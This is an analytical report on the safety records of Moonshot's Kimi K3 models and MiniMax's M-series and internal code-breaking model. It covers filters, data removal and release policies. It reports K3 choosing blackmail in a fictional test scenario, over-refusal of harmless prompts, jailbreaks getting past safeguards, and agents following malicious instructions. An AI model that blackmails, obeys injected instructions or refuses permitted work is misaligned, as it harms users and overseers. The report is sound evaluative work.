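Moonshot's version of K3 refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones. The weights alone refused 86.5% and 4%. Most of the harmless prompts sent to Moonshot's version came back with an empty answer, which Agarwal attributes to a filter that blocks them regardless of what the model would have said. The filter therefore stopped more unsafe prompts but also blocked many harmless ones, and it was absent when someone else hosted the model. The refusals that Moonshot had trained into K3 mostly remained.

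A larger difference appeared in a fictional scenario where K3 had an opportunity for blackmail. It took the opportunity in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% at Together. Agarwal also switched off K3's step-by-step reasoning in the Together version, so either that or the filter could explain the gap. The study is one person's work, and refusal figures in an appendix are hard to reconcile with those in the main text, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

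The filter seems to have been much stricter about biology than hacking. It blanked 93% of a standard set of biology questions, while UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards let it attempt cyberattacks. Neither body says whether its access ran through the same filter, so this difference in strictness is only a guess.

Few people could run K3 at home, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to serve it. But the experiment suggests that people could more easily rent an unfiltered copy from a company that has the chips. Whether they encounter any filter then depends on the hosting company's policy, not Moonshot's.

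### MiniMax

Researchers have published much less about MiniMax. The most direct outside source is the *MiniMax Agent* page in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT. The product runs on the company's M2 model and can plan long tasks, use a command line on virtual machines and connect to services such as GitHub and Slack.

The index lists "None found" for a safety framework, technical guardrails, safety evaluations, outside testing and a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. According to the index, tasks run on MiniMax's own servers, but the company does not disclose how it isolates them. Users can see a record of everything the agent does and stop it at any time.

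"None found" describes only what MiniMax has made public about this product, and the company did report safety training for MiniMax-01. The missing framework is a clearer failing, because MiniMax had promised one under the Seoul commitments. The researchers also entered "None found" for known incidents, which is mildly reassuring, though products that nobody outside the company has tested tend to have fewer known incidents.

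MiniMax announced M3 on 1 June 2026 as the first open-weight model to combine advanced coding, a memory for very long documents, and the ability to handle images and video and operate a desktop computer. It called these capabilities "table stakes" for leading closed models. The developers of those models also commonly publish safety evaluations, but MiniMax did not include them in its list. M3 needed such an evaluation more than M1 did, because a model that can operate a desktop can do more damage than one that only writes text.

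Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, compares models from 15 developers, including MiniMax, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The report covers models up to the third quarter of 2025. Its risk index for MiniMax rose early and then fell for hacking, biological risk and chemical risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen followed the same pattern, while scores for GPT and Claude models stayed low throughout.

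This is the best outside evidence in MiniMax's favour, but it is limited. Concordia measures both how capable a model is and how safely it behaves, so a falling index could reflect better refusals or weaker abilities in a dangerous field. The fall does not extend to loss of control, the fourth area Concordia tracks, and the data predate M3. Concordia AI later reported, in the titles of two updates in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, that safeguards against misuse were improving (May 2026) and that risk indices had risen severalfold (August 2026). Neither title singles out MiniMax or Moonshot.

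The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety, graded nine companies in July but left out both Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic came first with a C+, Zhipu (as Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud got D-, and DeepSeek got an F. The institute chose the companies partly from a model performance leaderboard on 11 April, three months before K3 came out, and also considered investment and region, so the omission is not a judgement on either firm's safety. The reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for having no published safety framework. Going by the AI Agent Index's evidence, they would have made the same criticism of MiniMax.

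Remler's report covers seven leading Chinese developers, including both firms, but its main conclusions are about Chinese AI as a group. It would be a mistake to apply them to MiniMax in particular. One of the most striking figures comes from DeepSeek's models: agents using them were 12 times more likely than US agents to follow malicious instructions.

No public test of M2 or M3 appears to match the two governments' tests of K3, so there is no basis for calling MiniMax's models safer or more dangerous than Moonshot's. Moonshot has the longer list of published failures, but K3 drew testers because it was unusually capable, and testers find faults. Published results don't show how far M3 would get on the cyber range or how often it would refuse a request for help with a weapon. Outside researchers could easily fill part of this gap by running ExploitBench on M3 without MiniMax's help, since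 the test is public and MiniMax describes the model as open-weight.

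## Limits on new models and a named safety head, October to December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 with an account of the model's hacking ability, which the K3 launch in July had lacked. Moonshot tested how well the model could write exploits (working attacks on software flaws), removed some hacking material from its training, and reported scores with and without the removal. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the account frank and unusual for a model launch. Six weeks after the launch, MiniMax restricted its new model, M4.

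### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro's training

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, which accounts for all its gains over K3. In the launch post on its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, translates roughly as "Kimi K3.1 Pro learned to break Linux without asking".

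General training could plausibly have this effect. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of a walking human, then spent 167 missions diagnosing problems and refining the controls until the figure stopped collapsing. When changing the rewards did not fix the arm movements, it tested how the simulator itself behaved. People who write exploits work in much the same way, by guessing what a program will do, testing the guess and trying again.

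K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's internal exploit test. K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% when no hacking data was removed from its training. Moonshot removed such data at two stages of training, and the version it released scored 81.0%. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about one sixth of the 57.2-point gain over K3.

The effect may be so small because the removal missed much of the relevant material, which a better filter could fix. Alternatively, most of the skill may come from ordinary coding ability. That would make data removal a weaker safeguard, because Moonshot cannot remove coding ability from a model it sells to programmers. The method probably works better for dangers that depend on specific facts, such as how to make a particular toxin, than for a general skill like hacking.

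The effect may be even weaker than it looks. The smallest test that could produce all three scores has 21 tasks, of which K3 would have solved 7, the unfiltered model 19 and the released model 17. If Moonshot used 21 tasks and ran each once, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which chance could easily explain. The rise from 7 to 17 would be much harder to explain by chance. A larger test, or many runs of each task, would make the reduction more convincing.

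Retries shrink the difference further. In two independent attempts, the released model would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered one.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing these numbers. If it had said only that it reduced the model's hacking ability, most readers would have assumed a larger reduction.

### Moonshot's case for releasing the weights

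Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argues that defenders benefit from capable open models, that closed models remain ahead, and that capability should spread gradually.

The point about defenders has some merit. A small software company could use K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in its own code without sending that code to a US developer or waiting for approval to use a restricted model. Gradual release could also give defenders time to fix the flaws that stronger closed models find first. But this helps only organisations that install the fixes, and a hospital with old, badly maintained computers may still be vulnerable years later.

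Moonshot's claim that closed models remain ahead is slightly at odds with the coding scores in Kimi's launch post. The post lists K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Closed models could still have a large lead in hacking, which the test doesn't measure. But if most of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill comes from its coding skill, that lead may be too narrow to support Moonshot's argument.

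The bigger problem is that the rule lets Moonshot release a model of any strength once a closed competitor has a stronger one, so the permitted level of danger rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic improves its models. The rule also ignores access. As with K3, a criminal may get more use from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one behind safeguards.

Data removal has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, since a clever prompt cannot bring out a skill that the model never learned. The main objection is that someone with the weights could restore the skill by training the model further on public examples of exploits. How much work that would take is an important question, but K3.1 Pro kept most of the skill, and its starting score of 81.0% suggests that a determined attacker might not need to retrain it.

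In November, the US AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI found that Moonshot's safeguards let through only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but up to 99.4% when attackers tried to bypass them. Trained refusals alone are therefore not a reliable way to prevent misuse of whatever hacking skill the models retain.

Moonshot has not published its exploit test, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tasks are. An 81% score on easy, well-known flaws would be much less alarming than the same score on recent flaws in a major browser. Testing K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, the public browser-flaw test that the UK and US governments ran on K3 in July, would give a much better idea of how dangerous the new model is.

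Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. On 26 October they were not yet out, and Maier pointed out that "open-weight" described an intention until their release. They were probably out by early December. MiniMax's launch post for M4 cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's measurements of Kimi K3.1 running on Nvidia's GB300 chips, and an outside firm would normally need the weights to make them. This does not establish that Moonshot met its deadline or that SemiAnalysis measured the Pro version.

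### MiniMax's code-breaking model

On 20 November, MiniMax published *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model* (2026). Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in encryption and related schemes. The company credits the work to an internal research model called MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM).

Many of the schemes MIM attacked were candidates in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Cryptographers submit designs, experts spend years trying to break them, and NIST turns a few of the survivors into standards. MiniMax took its targets from CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark by researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and elsewhere. The benchmark's harder tier has 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack, plus seven production-strength challenges.

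Four of the results were attacks on the designs themselves:

| Scheme | NIST competition | What MIM achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | SHA-3 (hash functions) | Found different inputs with the same fingerprint | 0.045 seconds |
| Blender-256 | SHA-3 (hash functions) | Found different inputs with the same fingerprint | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum | Recovered the shared secret | 2 seconds |
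| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum | Worked out an equivalent secret key from the public key | About 6 seconds |

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and it is useless for security if someone can easily make two files with the same fingerprint. Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, but MIM broke these two using ordinary computers. For LOCKER, it reduced the matrix in the central calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, about 700 million times smaller. This required a mathematical shortcut, not just more computing power.

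MIM also found more than a dozen unreported bugs in the sample code for such designs. In DRS, a signature scheme, the programmers had typed "&" instead of "&&", and MIM used the mistake to forge signatures in under a second. Bugs like this matter to anyone who copies the code, but fixing them doesn't change the design.

NIST adopted none of these schemes as a standard. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) calls the targets experimental. According to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), MiniMax stresses that the targets do not include mainstream standards such as AES, RSA or SHA-256, which protect most bank payments and web traffic. The closest to an established design on CoinLab's list is COLM, a winner of the separate CAESAR competition.

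MIM also solved 55 previously unsolved puzzles, out of 94, in a public challenge based on McEliece encryption. Chinese coverage focused on its speed. The *21st Century Business Herald* (2026) reported that one 64-core server took between 1.80 and 5.36 seconds on a task that had taken an Anthropic cluster 9.20 hours, and that admirers were calling MIM "40,000 times faster than Claude". Those times make it roughly 6,200 to 18,400 times faster, so the 40,000 figure must come from some other comparison. The two systems also used different hardware and, presumably, different methods.

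The attacks are fairly easy to believe, because MiniMax published papers and code, and others can run the code to see whether it recovers a secret. Outsiders cannot check how much of the work MIM did without human help, because they cannot use the model.

Experts told the *Herald* that the published results contained no practical break of a mainstream scheme. They also wanted leading developers to disclose whether those developers had tried their strongest models on systems already in use, and with what results. This request is sensible because it would be reassuring to learn that a model broke dozens of abandoned designs but failed against everything people rely on, and the public can learn this only if developers publish their failures too.

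### What MiniMax is holding back from M4

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December. Its launch post, *MiniMax M4* (2026), describes a model with 2.74 trillion parameters that can run on Chinese chips, including Huawei's. The company ranks M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it examined. One of those tasks is "RSI", presumably recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI.

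M4 can also work alone for a long time. It spent 24 hours building a web browser from an empty folder, making more than 4,000 tool calls and writing about 120,000 lines of code. The browser included its own JavaScript engine, the same kind of software that the two governments had asked K3 to attack. Building an engine is a different task from attacking one, but both require a detailed understanding of how it works.

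According to CoinLab, which relays a German report, MiniMax weakened the attack capabilities of M4's public version and offers a full "cyber edition" only to vetted research institutions. MiniMax is delaying the release of M4's weights over concerns about breaking encryption, and AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) gives no new date. MiniMax keeps MIM internal, with no public weights or paid access, but qualified researchers can request access by email.

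The accounts differ on which model broke the algorithms. In November MiniMax credited MIM. AIAIAI.FYI, summarising an interview in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the company's head of AI safety credited "an M4 model". Both could be true if MIM is an early or unrestricted version of M4. The delay would then make good sense, since anyone with M4's weights might be able to restore what MiniMax had weakened. If MIM is a separate and stronger model, M4's weights are less worrying and the delay is more of a precaution.

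The Russian site SecurityLab published a more alarming report, Antipov's December article on M4, under a headline claiming that MiniMax had created an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers. Antipov opens with the milder claim that M4 showed such dangerous hacking abilities in tests that MiniMax had to limit some of them before release. Companies often test a model's hacking ability on their own systems, so any such attack could have been part of an authorised test, and the headline alone is poor evidence that MiniMax lost control of M4.

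The same article reports that MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training computing power for reinforcement learning and plans to raise that to 50% in future versions. When Moonshot scaled up reinforcement learning, exploit-writing rose from 33.3% to 90.5%. If M4's successors follow the same pattern, their hacking ability will rise even if MiniMax doesn't aim for it, and the company will have to test for it in each new version.

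### Li Guancheng and Yan Junjie

MiniMax's head of AI safety is Li Guancheng, also known as "Atum". The company's May list of senior managers did not include the title. MiniMax's 2024 promise to appoint a safety leader did not require it to name that person, so putting Li forward for interviews goes slightly beyond the promise.

Li's clearest public position is in the headline of the *South China Morning Post* interview of 7 December, "Restricted, closed-source AI may be needed amid encryption concerns". The view is notable because Li heads safety at a company that has built much of its reputation on open weights.

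There is a good argument for letting trusted researchers use a model first if it might break an encryption standard. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw within days, but replacing a broken encryption standard takes years because banks, phones and government systems all have to change. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages could also read them once the encryption is broken. The argument is weaker for MIM because it has not publicly broken anything in wide use, so the restriction guards against what the next model might do.

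Restriction also has drawbacks, because it leaves MiniMax to decide which researchers are trustworthy and prevents most outsiders from checking what the model can do. It may also help MiniMax commercially, though that doesn't mean Li is insincere. A model too dangerous to release attracts attention, and a company can charge more for a model that nobody can download.

Li's position is hard to reconcile with the slogan "AI for everyone". Yan said in 2025 that AGI must serve the many, but a cyber edition restricted to vetted institutions is available to very few users. The two positions are consistent only if MiniMax makes an exception for capabilities that could harm the people it wants to serve. That exception would be reasonable, and it would be the first real limit on Yan's slogan.

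On 6 December Yan gave his own account of the year at an event for MiniMax's partners, according to Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026). He said that after M3 failed to meet expectations, MiniMax narrowed its goals and put the whole company to work on its language model, and that it rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the year. He also said MiniMax must be extremely efficient to keep pushing the frontier of intelligence, because it has far less computing power than its US rivals.

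These reasons are technical and commercial, so they do little to explain the new restrictions. The reorganisation could still help or hurt safety work. With everyone working on one model, safety staff may find it easier to influence how the company trains it. But safety tests need computing power, and a company desperately short of it may be tempted to test less. A safety head who wanted to stop a release would probably also have had to persuade Yan.

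### How the two release rules differ

Moonshot has stated a general rule and published the scores behind its decision, but its cut was small and it planned to release the weights within two weeks of launch. MiniMax has gone further in practice by holding back M4's weights and limiting who can use the full version. Neither CoinLab nor AIAIAI.FYI reports how much MiniMax weakened M4's abilities, or what result would persuade it to release the weights.

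MiniMax's approach is safer until the company publishes the weights, because it can still change its mind and can cut off a customer who misuses the hosted model. After that, outsiders would need at least a before-and-after score like Moonshot's to judge the risk.
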